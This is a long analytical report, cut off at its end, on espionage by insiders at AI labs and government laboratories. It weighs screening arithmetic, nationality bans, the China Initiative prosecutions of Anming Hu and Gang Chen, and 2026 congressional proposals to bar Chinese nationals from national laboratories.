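xAI's claims against Xuechen Li involve no foreign state at all. The company sued its former engineer in August 2025. It alleges that he copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, after selling about $7 million of xAI shares and accepting a job at OpenAI, and that he admitted the copying in writing. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI's allegations are civil claims, which it has still to prove at a trial. A check at hiring would have found a machine-learning researcher with a Stanford doctorate. The alleged motive, an offer from a competitor, arose a year and a half later.

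American companies have long dealt with this kind of theft. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer at Google, took confidential files on self-driving cars and went on to run Uber's self-driving project. He pleaded guilty and received an 18-month sentence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. That was 50% longer than Ding's sentence. President Trump pardoned him in 2021. Guarding against foreign intelligence services catches only some of the people who might take a lab's secrets, and the lab loses much the same material whoever the buyer is.

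In the four cases where the timing is clear, the alleged wrongdoing began after the person had been in the job for at least a year. This suggests that checks at hiring would not catch much. But the pattern may partly reflect who gets caught, since a trained agent who joined a company to steal would presumably be more careful than Ding.

### Can Beijing compel its citizens?

People who want to exclude Chinese citizens altogether argue that a clean record is irrelevant. They point to Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which Mahmood cited to Congress. It obliges citizens to help state intelligence and to keep quiet about it, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for that help. Many Chinese researchers in America also have parents, siblings or property in China, which the state can use to pressure them. By this argument, a researcher who loves his job and has never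 met an official could become an agent after one telephone call, and a background check done beforehand would have found nothing to predict it.

The law's wording gives this argument some support. Article 7 has no exception for citizens living abroad, though it says people must cooperate "in accordance with law". The law's penalties, in Article 28, are for obstructing intelligence work, and they consist of up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco who ignored a request would face no penalty until he went home.

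Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, argued in 2024 that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law matters less than either side supposes. In his view, a government with few legal limits on its power can pressure people with or without Article 7, and repealing it would not make anyone safer. If he is right, the main question is how often the Chinese state pressures engineers.

Chinese officials do pressure people's relatives. The best-documented targets are exiled dissidents, Uyghurs and people Beijing wants to bring home for trial. In 2023 an American jury convicted three men over a campaign against a New Jersey resident and his family. The organizers had flown his elderly father over from China to urge him to return. These cases show that the state is able and willing to threaten families over something it cares about, and it plainly cares about frontier AI.

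In published cases of technology theft, though, the usual method is an offer, and none of the cases here involves a threat to anyone's family. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, approached a GE Aviation engineer in 2017 through an invitation to speak at a Chinese university, with travel expenses and a fee. The FBI learned of it, the engineer cooperated, and an American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022. He went home two years later in a prisoner exchange. Ding wanted to run a company, and Abouammo took a watch and cash. By the prosecutors' own account, the Saudi state was generous to Alfozan. Its consulate offered to cover his whole bond, which Judge Tse said read like "a complete blank check".

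Coercion may be under-recorded. An engineer who gives in to a threat against his mother has strong reasons to hide it, and one who refuses may tell only the FBI. People who boast or act out of greed end up in court more often than people who act out of fear. The lack of public cases therefore shows that coercion is not the usual route in cases that go to trial, but we don't know how often it succeeds undetected.

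Even if the argument is entirely right, citizenship is a poor guide to who is exposed. Naturalised Americans may have parents in China too, while a Chinese citizen whose close family all live in Vancouver is much harder to threaten. A lab could ask about relatives and let staff report approaches without fear of losing their jobs. If people are dismissed for admitting they have been threatened, others will keep quiet, and the lab will lose the one source that could warn it.

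### How often do immigrants spy?

The broadest count is in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021) by Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He identified 1,485 people who spied or committed related crimes on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 in the United States, and he could not establish the birthplace of 12. People born in China, Mexico, Iran, Taiwan and Russia made up about 35 per cent of the total.

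Nowrasteh estimated the yearly chance that a person would spy and be identified at 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans and 1 in 2.2 million for the foreign-born, about six times as high. Dividing his totals by the average size of each population gives a ratio of roughly eleven to one, so sixfold is probably a low estimate. Identified spies were extremely rare in both groups.

These figures are of limited use to a lab. They group people by birthplace, counting naturalised citizens as foreign-born, so a lab can't infer anything from them about visa holders in particular. They include related offences such as illegal arms exports, which is presumably why Mexico ranks so high. Most of the spying was against government, and about 16 per cent of the spies, or some 240 people in 30 years, targeted companies. The count also depends on whom investigators pursued. If the FBI looked harder at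 Chinese-born scientists than at others, it would have found more spies among them and also suspected more innocent people.

The Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has for decades studied a narrower group, American citizens who spied, most of whom worked in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or elsewhere in government. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), by Katherine Herbig, who wrote most of these studies, found that about a third of those who began spying after 1990 were naturalised, up from about a fifth in earlier decades. Naturalised citizens were then 5 to 7 per cent of the population, so they too were over-represented. Recent spies were also more likely to have relatives or other attachments abroad and to act from divided loyalties.

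About two-thirds of the post-1990 spies volunteered without being recruited, and some 80 per cent received no money. Checking for debts, which takes up much of a traditional clearance investigation, would have missed many of them. The whole series covers only about 200 people over nearly seventy years, so a few cases can shift a percentage. Most of the Americans caught spying were born in the United States, and many held security clearances. Because the studies include only citizens, they can't show how often foreign nationals spy.

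Neither source measures the risk at a frontier lab, where a few thousand people work on something that several governments badly want. Taken literally, Nowrasteh's rate for the foreign-born would mean one identified spy among 2,000 foreign staff about every 1,100 years. But a lab is a far better target than the average workplace, and many spies go unidentified. If those two factors made the true rate 100 times higher, there would be one spy about every 11 years. At 1,000 times higher, there would be about one a year. Nobody knows which multiplier is right, and whether mass screening is worthwhile depends almost entirely on it.

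### What a screen finds among 2,000 people

Suppose a company has 2,000 foreign staff, two of whom are agents. That rate is high by Nowrasteh's figures but low to people who believe foreign services are already inside the labs. Suppose also that the company's screening catches 80 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

The screen will catch 1.6 of the two agents on average. It will also flag 5 per cent of the 1,998 innocent people, or about 100. The company's list will have about 102 names, of whom one or two are agents. A person on the list is therefore more than 98 per cent likely to be innocent, even though the screen is right about 95 per cent of the time. There are so many more innocent people than agents that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than agents caught.

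The screen will also miss some agents. If its results for the two agents are independent, it catches both 64 per cent of the time, only one 32 per cent of the time and neither 4 per cent of the time. That leaves a 36 per cent chance that at least one agent is still at work, now with a clean result on file.

Changing the assumptions changes the list a good deal:

| Assumption | Agents flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of the list who are agents |
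|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents among 2,000, 5% false alarms | 1.6 | 100 | 1.6% |
| No agents at all | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 20 agents among 2,000 | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| 2 agents, 1% false alarms | 1.6 | 20 | 7% |
| 2 agents, 16% false alarms | 1.6 | 320 | 0.5% |
| Screen only the 200 people with most access, both agents among them | 1.6 | 10 | 14% |

Screening would flag almost as many people at a company with no foreign agents as at one with two. A security team that flags 100 people has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the company has a problem, though it may feel that it has found one. Screening a smaller group helps only if the agents are in it. That is reasonable to assume when the concern is theft of model weights, which few people can copy, but not when it is theft of research ideas that circulate on internal chat.

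The row with 16 per cent false alarms comes from the best-known calculation of this kind, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council's committee considered 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, which is the same proportion as two in 2,000. It assumed a more accurate lie detector than it thought realistic for screening. The test would flag 1,606 people, 1,598 of them loyal, if it were set to catch eight of the ten spies. If it were instead set to flag only about 40 loyal employees, it would miss eight of the spies.

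The committee concluded that polygraph screening was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on, and warned that a passed test could make agencies careless. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had passed two polygraph examinations while selling secrets to Moscow.

A screen with 80 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms looks optimistic next to that calculation. Its false-alarm rate is less than a third of the committee's, and no published study shows that questionnaires, interviews and travel records perform that well on engineers. The mistakes would also be systematic, because a screen that looks for foreign contacts, regular travel and relatives in certain countries will mostly flag people who have ordinary families there. Adding a second test of the same kind may help little, since both will flag someone who calls his parents in Tehran every week.

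The 80 per cent figure is also too high if the company screens people only when it hires them, because there is nothing to detect at the interview in someone who becomes an agent two years later. If half of all agents turn after they join, screening at hiring catches at most 40 per cent of them, or 0.8 of the two, and still flags the same 100 innocent people. In the known cases, more than half seem to have turned after joining. This is the main argument for monitoring what staff do with files and accounts, as Google's systems did with Samaneh Ghandali.

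Whether a 102-name list is tolerable depends on what happens to the people on it. If each gets a private conversation and ten hours of an investigator's time, the work takes about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year for one person. A lab that spends billions on computing can easily afford that. If the lab removes them from their projects or leaks their names, it harms about 62 innocent people for every agent it finds, and some of the other researchers will leave for an employer that doesn't treat them as suspects.

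### Excluding a nationality instead

A ban can remove agents without identifying them. If both agents are Chinese citizens and the company dismisses every Chinese citizen, it will remove both, along with anyone Beijing might have coerced later. For people who accept the compulsion argument, this is the ban's great advantage, which better interviewing could not match.

Banning Chinese citizens would harm far more innocent people for each agent removed than screening would. Under the middle assumptions used earlier for a lab of 1,000 researchers, 175 of its 330 foreign nationals were Chinese citizens. In the same proportion, 2,000 foreign staff would include about 1,060. The company would dismiss 1,058 innocent people to remove two agents, or 529 for each, compared with 62 affected for each agent the screen catches. Those 529 would lose their jobs, while the 62 might lose an afternoon. The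 ban makes sense only if the harm one agent would do exceeds the value of more than 500 researchers' work. If the two agents serve another government or hold American passports, the company would dismiss all 1,060 and still employ both agents.

The known cases test this better than an imaginary company does. Four of the people involved have a citizenship on the public record:

| Person | Ban on Chinese citizens, including green-card holders | Bar on foreign persons under export rules | Bar on all foreign nationals |
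|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Excluded | Covered when Google hired him in 2019, no longer covered when the thefts began | Excluded |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | Not excluded | Not covered; permanent resident since 2020 | Excluded |
| Ali Alzabarah | Not excluded | Depends on his immigration status at the time | Excluded |
| Ahmad Abouammo | Not excluded | Not covered; US citizen | Not excluded |

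A ban on Chinese citizens would have stopped one of the four. Stopping three would have required a ban on all foreign nationals, which would have removed about 330 of the lab's 1,000 researchers under the same middle assumptions. Even three overstates the benefit of a permanent ban, because Alfozan was about to become a citizen. If he had been naturalised a few months earlier, no rule based on citizenship would have applied to him.

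Four people are too few to calculate a rate, and the two Saudi cases at Twitter were part of one operation. Beijing's best agents may also be missing from the list because they were good enough to avoid being caught. But foreign intelligence services adapt to rules. If a lab barred Chinese citizens, a service would look for someone who could work there, such as a contractor with debts or an American engineer with a grievance. Most of the spies in Herbig's files were Americans by birth, and a lab that had removed its Chinese staff would have less reason to look for American-born spies.

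## What did the China Initiative do, and what does it show?

The China Initiative was a US Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It aimed to catch people who stole American technology for the Chinese state, but became best known for charging university scientists with leaving Chinese jobs off their paperwork. Several of those cases failed. People who worry about profiling still cite the programme as a warning, while some China hawks think the government ended it too soon.

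### From stolen chips to grant forms

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on the day he unveiled charges against two chipmakers, Taiwan's UMC and China's Fujian Jinhua, for taking memory-chip secrets from the American company Micron. In *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage*, Sessions (2018) valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion and warned that an employee could take years of research out of the door in minutes. Security researchers now give a similar warning about frontier labs. UMC later pleaded guilty and agreed to a $60 million fine, and a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

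The China Initiative targeted universities from the start. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2020) lists among the initiative's goals a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and defence companies whom China had co-opted into passing on technology. Prosecutors paid particular attention to Chinese "talent plans" like the one Ding later applied for. The department said typical contracts required recruits to publish in the Chinese sponsor's name, let the sponsor claim patents and other rights, and recruit colleagues.

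Joining such a plan is legal, as a senior department official acknowledged in 2020, and the research is often not secret. So prosecutors charged academics with hiding the arrangement from American universities and funding agencies. They argued that a researcher who lies about a second employer prevents institutions from checking for conflicts of interest. These cases were also easier to build than theft cases, because prosecutors needed a Chinese contract and an American form that didn't mention it, but didn't have to prove that anyone had passed on a secret.

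The Justice Department's two-year review, which appears in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *The China Initiative* (2020), counted five economic espionage cases since the launch and more than ten trade-secret theft cases with an alleged link to China. In the second year, prosecutors charged ten academics with fraud, false statements, tax offences, smuggling and other crimes, and had convicted three by the time of the review. The FBI's director said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every ten hours.

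The fullest outside count is a database that MIT Technology Review reporters published in December 2021. It lists 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", mostly undisclosed ties. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. The rest had not all been cleared, since some cases were still open and some defendants, such as the Chinese soldiers accused of hacking the credit agency Equifax, were beyond the reach of American courts.

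Nobody outside the Justice Department could say exactly what made something a China Initiative case. In internal emails later released to the public (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021), Marc Raimondi, a former department spokesman, wrote about a reporter who had asked why only 17 of the 75 cases on the official list involved economic espionage. He had told her that the Initiative was never limited to that charge, and compared it to a ransomware task force, which would also count a related money-laundering case as its own. She had also asked about a man extradited for financing turtle smuggling. Raimondi was surprised to find him on the list, and the press office removed the case because it had nothing to do with the Chinese government.

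In the same update, the office removed from its list the cases that had ended in dismissal or acquittal. The department told congressional auditors that the original announcements stayed online with a note of the outcome. APA Justice, which campaigns for Asian American scientists, objected in *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* that the shortened list made the programme look more successful than it had been. By the group's count, nine of the 24 academic and government scientists charged had won an acquittal or dismissal.

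### Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology researcher and naturalised Canadian citizen, joined the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in November 2013. He also worked part-time for the Beijing University of Technology, where he had once studied. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee describes a contract for 2016 to 2018 that paid about 30,000 yuan ($4,700) a month for at least two months' work a year. Hu answered "no" when asked about outside employment on six University of Tennessee disclosure forms between 2013 and 2019, and he left the Beijing job off his tenure application. But his annual reports to the University of Tennessee mentioned a visiting student from the Beijing university, and some of the papers he listed in them named both universities as his employers.

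The FBI first approached Hu because it had information that he belonged to Thousand Talents, the best-known Chinese talent plan. Hu denied it when an agent, Kujtim Sadiku, interviewed him in April 2018, and Sadiku testified that he believed him. WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, reported that agents also urged Hu to attend a conference in China and tell them afterwards what he had seen there. He had already turned down the invitation. Hu talked freely, without a lawyer, and mentioned his NASA research grants. Sadiku knew nothing about NASA grants, so he went away to read about them.

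Congress forbids NASA to fund projects that collaborate bilaterally with China or a Chinese-owned company, and NASA counts Chinese universities as companies under this ban. It was unclear whether the ban covered a professor at an American university who had a second job in Beijing. The University of Tennessee told staff in training slides that it did not regard its own faculty as "entities of China". In a March 2019 slide, it did say that researchers on NASA projects could not have a current Chinese affiliation, but Hu had already submitted his applications by then. He had also attached a letter from a Beijing colleague to a 2016 proposal, and he dropped the colleague from the project when NASA's contractor objected, according to *Recent Case Developments Indicate Increased Judicial Scrutiny on China Initiative Prosecutions* (2021), a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

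When Hu applied for a second NASA grant, agents told a university administrator that they suspected him of spying and of hiding his Chinese ties, and asked her to submit the paperwork as usual. She worried about signing something that the FBI considered fraudulent, but the university's lawyer told her to go ahead. The FBI had Hu placed on the no-fly list and watched him and his son for two years. Sadiku later admitted in court that he had falsely accused Hu of being a spy and had used the accusation to press him to spy for the United States, according to The Hill's *Federal agents admit to falsely accusing Chinese professor of being a spy*, which cites the Knoxville News Sentinel.

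Agents arrested Hu in February 2020. Prosecutors charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements. Four of the six counts rested on invoices worth about $31,000 in total. He lost his job and then his visa, so his son, a student at Tennessee, had to leave the country. Hu spent months confined to his house and yard.

The jury could not agree on a verdict in June 2021, and one juror called the prosecution "the most ridiculous case". Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but in September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count. He reasoned that NASA had received the research it paid for, so Hu had not cheated the agency, whatever he had concealed about China. Varlan also rejected the claim that leaving the Beijing job off the university's forms was a scheme against NASA. The university's policy gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what researchers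 should report, and two months at Hu's contract rate came to about $9,400. The University of Tennessee later reinstated him with tenure, back pay and $300,000 to rebuild his laboratory.

Hu did leave the Beijing job off his forms, and the university's provost testified that he would have expected to see it. An employer could reasonably have asked Hu to explain the omission, and perhaps disciplined him. The government tried to convict him of six federal crimes over it after its espionage theory failed.

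### Gang Chen

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was born in China and is a naturalised American citizen. Agents arrested him in January 2021, six days before President Trump's first term ended. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, alleging that he had left his positions and advisory work in China out of a 2017 grant application to the Energy Department. They also charged him with failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement on a tax return. Andrew Lelling, the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, said the allegations implied that the case was "not just about greed, but about loyalty to China".

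Prosecutors also pointed to $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT, which paid for Chen's defence, replied that the money funded a partnership with the institute and not with him personally. Energy Department officials then told prosecutors that the application had not required Chen to list the affiliations and that the department would have funded him anyway. That left the fraud charge without a basis, because an omission that could not have influenced the decision is not material. In January 2022 the government dropped the case, conceding that it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022). The case had lasted 371 days, which Chen called a living hell.

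Neither Chen nor Hu was a Chinese citizen when he was arrested, so the ban on Chinese citizens that some hawks now propose would not have applied to them.

### A theft that held up in court

On 27 February 2020, the day the department announced Hu's arrest, it also announced a 24-month prison sentence for Hongjin Tan, a Chinese citizen and US permanent resident who had worked as a scientist on battery materials for the American oil company Phillips 66 in Oklahoma. Tan resigned in December 2018, saying he was returning to China to be with his family. The company reviewed his computer activity, found that he had downloaded hundreds of files, and called the FBI. Agents found on his laptop an employment agreement with a Chinese maker of battery materials. He pleaded guilty, and the government valued what he took at more than $1 billion.

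Phillips 66 caught Tan by checking what he had copied when he was leaving the company. The evidence concerned the theft itself, and no one had to judge his loyalty. The programme also won convictions in similar cases, including that of a researcher at an Ohio children's hospital who was sentenced to 33 months for conspiring to steal trade secrets. If the Initiative had consisted only of such cases, it would probably have caused much less controversy.

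### Why the department ended it

The programme was already losing cases by the summer of 2021. That July, the Justice Department dropped five of the cases it had brought a year earlier against Chinese researchers accused of hiding ties to the Chinese military on their visa applications. FBI analysts had written internally that Chinese citizens can belong to the military's civilian service, and that such an affiliation did not reliably show that someone was deliberately hiding a military background. They considered it even weaker evidence of technology transfer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). Defence lawyers told Law360, a legal news service, that documents from these cases showed pressure from the top overriding sceptics inside the government.

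Lelling, who had sat on the China Initiative's steering committee, wrote in December 2021 that it had lost its focus and that the department should shut down parts of it. Matthew Olsen, the new head of the department's National Security Division, was then reviewing the programme, and he announced its end on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said he believed genuine security concerns had driven the cases. But he concluded that grouping them under one country's name had helped create the impression that the department applied a lower standard to conduct involving China, or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. He thought this impression made the country less safe by alienating the communities that Beijing targets.

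Olsen replaced the Initiative with a strategy covering several hostile states, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Prosecutors weighing a case against an academic would now consider the evidence of intent, whether the omission mattered to the funder, and whether the case had any link to national or economic security. The prosecutions of Hu and Chen would have had trouble passing this test. Researchers who voluntarily corrected earlier omissions would also be less likely to face charges.

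*DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative* (Ellis, 2022), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the programme had many successes, that advocacy groups and the media had misrepresented it, and that the government should revive it. Ellis is right about the successes, but most of them were ordinary theft and espionage cases, which Olsen promised to keep bringing. The government did not need the China Initiative to prosecute Tan, and it had charged Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer in the GE Aviation case, before the Initiative began.

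### What it did to scientists

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 tenured and tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent at American universities from December 2021 to March 2022, while the programme was collapsing. They published the results in PNAS in 2023. Seventy-two per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent said they were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them.

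These figures are alarming, but people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and nobody had asked the same questions before 2018. Attacks on Asian Americans during the pandemic would also have frightened respondents. *Presumed Competent*, a review of research on Asian Americans' careers, attributes the fear and the reluctance to apply for grants to the Initiative, but a single survey can't separate the Initiative's effect from that of other events in those years.

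*House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) says that the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States each year rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021, and that the Initiative accelerated the losses. The Initiative can explain only part of the rise, because it did not exist for the first eight of those years, when China's universities were already improving quickly. Many more scientists evidently think about leaving than leave, and the effect on departures among leading AI researchers looks small, since most of those whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in America through the Initiative's years.

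The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, began its own investigations in 2018 into grant holders who had not reported foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, used the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had collaborated with researchers in China and those who had collaborated with researchers in other countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive than the others, especially after accounting for the impact of their papers. The drop was sharper in fields that had relied more on NIH money and worked more with China.

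This design is better than a survey, because both groups lived through the same pandemic and changes in American funding. It can't fully rule out other causes, since China kept its borders closed longer than most countries, which would have especially hurt joint projects with Chinese laboratories. The researchers also interviewed 12 scientists, about half of them of Chinese heritage. Most said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost NIH funding for several years. The 12 were reluctant to start new projects with Chinese institutions or continue existing ones. The government may have partly wanted this reluctance, but it did not want lower output. In 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged that the government's actions had created a difficult climate for Asian researchers.

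*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), by the lawyer Andrew Kim, examines whom the government charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, covering 136 cases with 187 defendants. Court records do not usually give a defendant's race, so Kim inferred it from names. On this measure, people of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants up to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. The imbalance therefore predates the Initiative, and ending the programme would not by itself have removed it. The figures can't show whether the increase came from more people stealing for China or from the FBI looking harder at people with Chinese names.

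Kim's 2021 update for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, found that more than 20 per cent of defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted of anything, compared with 11 per cent of those of Western descent, according to South China Morning Post's *US espionage prosecutions ‘discriminatory’ against Chinese and Asian defendants*. If prosecutors demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, the two rates should be similar. The gap suggests they brought weaker cases against defendants of Chinese descent, though it would also appear if more of those defendants had fled before trial.

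The update also found that just under half of all defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China, which MIT Technology Review called far lower than the officials' figures. The department had said that China stood to benefit in about 80 per cent of economic espionage prosecutions and that about 60 per cent of trade-secret cases had some link to China. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the 80 per cent covers only theft for a foreign government, a small group in which China would naturally feature heavily, while Kim's figure covers everyone charged under the Act since 1996. China was involved in a large share of the cases on either count.

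### Attempts to bring it back

In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a successor to the China Initiative, called the CCP Initiative after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate never voted on it. A year later the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to approve a 2026 spending package with instructions to the Justice Department to restore the old programme's policies. Representative Tom Cole said the provision was necessary to counter Chinese theft of technology. Eighty-two groups backed a letter from the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus opposing it, and lawmakers removed the instructions in January 2026.

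The Justice Department has not formally brought the programme back, but some defence lawyers think it has done so in practice. At a panel in 2026 Robert Fisher, who had defended Gang Chen, said that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" and that most of the new investigations had not led to charges. NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* reports that another lawyer, Clay Zhu, said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement, which he said attracted less attention and worked better. Both men represent people under investigation, and without public charges it is hard to check how many cases there are.

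Agents have made some arrests. In November 2025 they detained Youhuang Xiang, a research scholar at Indiana University, at a Chicago airport. They accused him of smuggling *E. coli* samples and concealing his Communist Party membership. He spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was sent back to China.

Other changes point the opposite way. Prosecuting unregistered foreign agents was another of the Initiative's original priorities, but a February 2025 department memo limited such criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage. In October 2026 the department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate cases against foreign state actors, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse advanced AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes a mandate that singles out no country. A case like Ding's could well go to this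 task force, so the cases it chooses will matter more to the labs than whether anyone revives the Initiative's name.

After the November 2026 elections, the head of the National Security Division announced that he would resign, and Democrats are due to take control of Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Chief Vows 'We Will Not Back Down'*. Democrats led much of the opposition to reviving the China Initiative, so a law to bring it back looks unlikely in the next two years. The Justice Department could still restart the programme without one, since Sessions created the original by his own order.

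### How far the comparison with the labs holds

The collapse of Hu's and Chen's cases is little evidence either way on whether labs should vet their staff. Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that each man had set out to cheat a federal agency. A lab only has to decide whether it trusts someone with its model weights, and it can refuse access without accusing the person of anything. Labs also have more to lose than universities, whose scientists publish most of their work. A frontier lab's weights and training methods are valuable largely because competitors don't have them. Nobody showed that Hu or Chen had passed on a secret. Tan's case is a closer parallel to the threat labs face, and it supports checking what people copy.

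The Initiative's trouble with evidence does carry over to AI labs. The FBI could search Hu's computer, watch him for two years and question his employer, and it still mistook an ordinary academic connection for espionage. A lab's security office has weaker tools and would look at similar facts, such as a degree from a Chinese university, a former colleague in Beijing or a summer job there. FBI analysts found that they could learn little even from a military affiliation. As the earlier screening arithmetic suggests, most people flagged because of these facts will have done nothing wrong.

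Hu's experience also matters because vetting depends on people telling the truth. He volunteered the information that led to his prosecution, and other researchers will have concluded that it is risky to talk to investigators. The "Private SF-86" that Thiergart and colleagues want every lab employee to fill in asks for far more than Tennessee's form did, so honest people will make more mistakes on it. If a lab dismisses people for innocent omissions, its staff will learn to say as little as possible. It could instead specify which jobs, payments and contacts it wants to know about, and let people correct their answers without penalty, as Olsen's policy encouraged grant holders to do.

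Lab vetting could give innocent people less chance to defend themselves than the Initiative's prosecutions did. Hu had a jury, a lawyer who could cross-examine the FBI, and a judge who wrote 52 pages explaining why the government was wrong. An engineer whom a lab quietly moves off a project may never learn the reason, and nobody outside the lab will find out if it made a mistake. A lawyer who advised as many as ten researchers under suspicion told the Los Angeles Times that universities had fired almost all of them or pressed them to leave. People on visas may also have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

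The evidence on fear is harder to apply to AI labs. Xie's respondents were professors, many of whom depended on federal grants and worried about joint projects with China. Most lab researchers don't apply for federal grants, and checks explained before hiring would probably frighten people less than an unexpected visit from the FBI. But lab researchers can leave more easily than tenured professors, because competitors in China and elsewhere want to hire them.

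Olsen's objection to naming a country applies at least as strongly when a company does it. A lab that investigates only its Chinese staff would alienate the people it most needs to hear from when an intelligence service contacts them.

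## What has Washington asked for, and what happened when foreign staff were cut off?

In 2026 Washington was strictest about foreign researchers at government-owned laboratories. Private AI companies mostly faced questions, then draft laws that would require them to report how they vet staff. Only the Commerce Department cut off foreign employees' access to frontier models, for about two weeks in June, because of a suspected weakness in a model's safeguards. No official publicly accused an employee of wrongdoing.

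### The national laboratories

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from basic science to nuclear weapons. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme that draws on them to keep America ahead of China in AI. Two months later, eleven Republican senators asked the Energy Secretary to deny Chinese nationals access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology" (Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). They were led by Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, and Mike Lee, who chairs the committee that oversees the laboratories.

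The senators' figure of about 3,200 approvals in fiscal 2024 leaves out green-card holders. The senators guessed that hundreds or thousands more Chinese citizens worked at the laboratories with green cards. They did not exempt these people from the ban, and The Washington Times read the letter as a call to expel resident aliens too.

The senators also argued that vetting would miss ties to the Communist Party because China hides them. Congress could relieve the overwhelmed screeners by paying for more of them. Hidden party ties are harder to deal with, but a laboratory can limit the harm by controlling what each visitor can access. Only the objection about compulsion by Beijing would still hold if vetting worked perfectly.

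In June Cotton and Lee wrote again with newer numbers, in a letter published by Senator Mike Lee's office (2026). In fiscal 2025 Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short-term visits, held 1,300 long-term research assignments and filled 2,100 jobs at the laboratories. The visits and assignments totaled 3,200, the same as the year before, so the number of outside researchers may hardly have changed. The 2,100 employees may include the green-card holders the senators left out in January, but they did not explain how the groups overlap.

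Cotton and Lee also asked whether any Chinese nationals had access to export-controlled technology and, if so, how many. Five months after calling for a ban, they apparently did not know how many of the people it would remove had access to anything sensitive. The 3,200 approvals show only how many Chinese citizens entered the laboratories, where much of the work is ordinary research that scientists later publish.

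Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) repeats a claim that a larger number, 28,028 Chinese nationals, visited the laboratories in the three years to August 2024. Adding the article's 304 Iranians and 1,608 Russians makes just under 30,000, which the article also gives as the number of trips, so these figures may count repeat visitors more than once.

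Cotton and Lee had already put their proposal into a bill, the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, in March 2025. Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office. In August 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, put forward a House version. It would shut out citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba and cancel any approvals they already hold. After consulting the department's counterintelligence chief, the Energy Secretary could waive the ban for someone whose access had benefits that outweighed the risk, and would have to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

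With the waiver, officials would still review people individually, but they would refuse each one unless they were willing to defend an approval to Congress. Supporters of ordinary case-by-case review don't want this presumption of refusal. Just Security's contributors, writing about AI companies, argue that a person's contacts and conduct should decide the outcome. At a national laboratory, that approach would let officials admit a Chinese physicist who does open research and refuse one who wants to join an export-controlled project. It would also require them to check people properly, so the senators' complaint about overwhelmed screeners is serious.

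### Questions for nine companies

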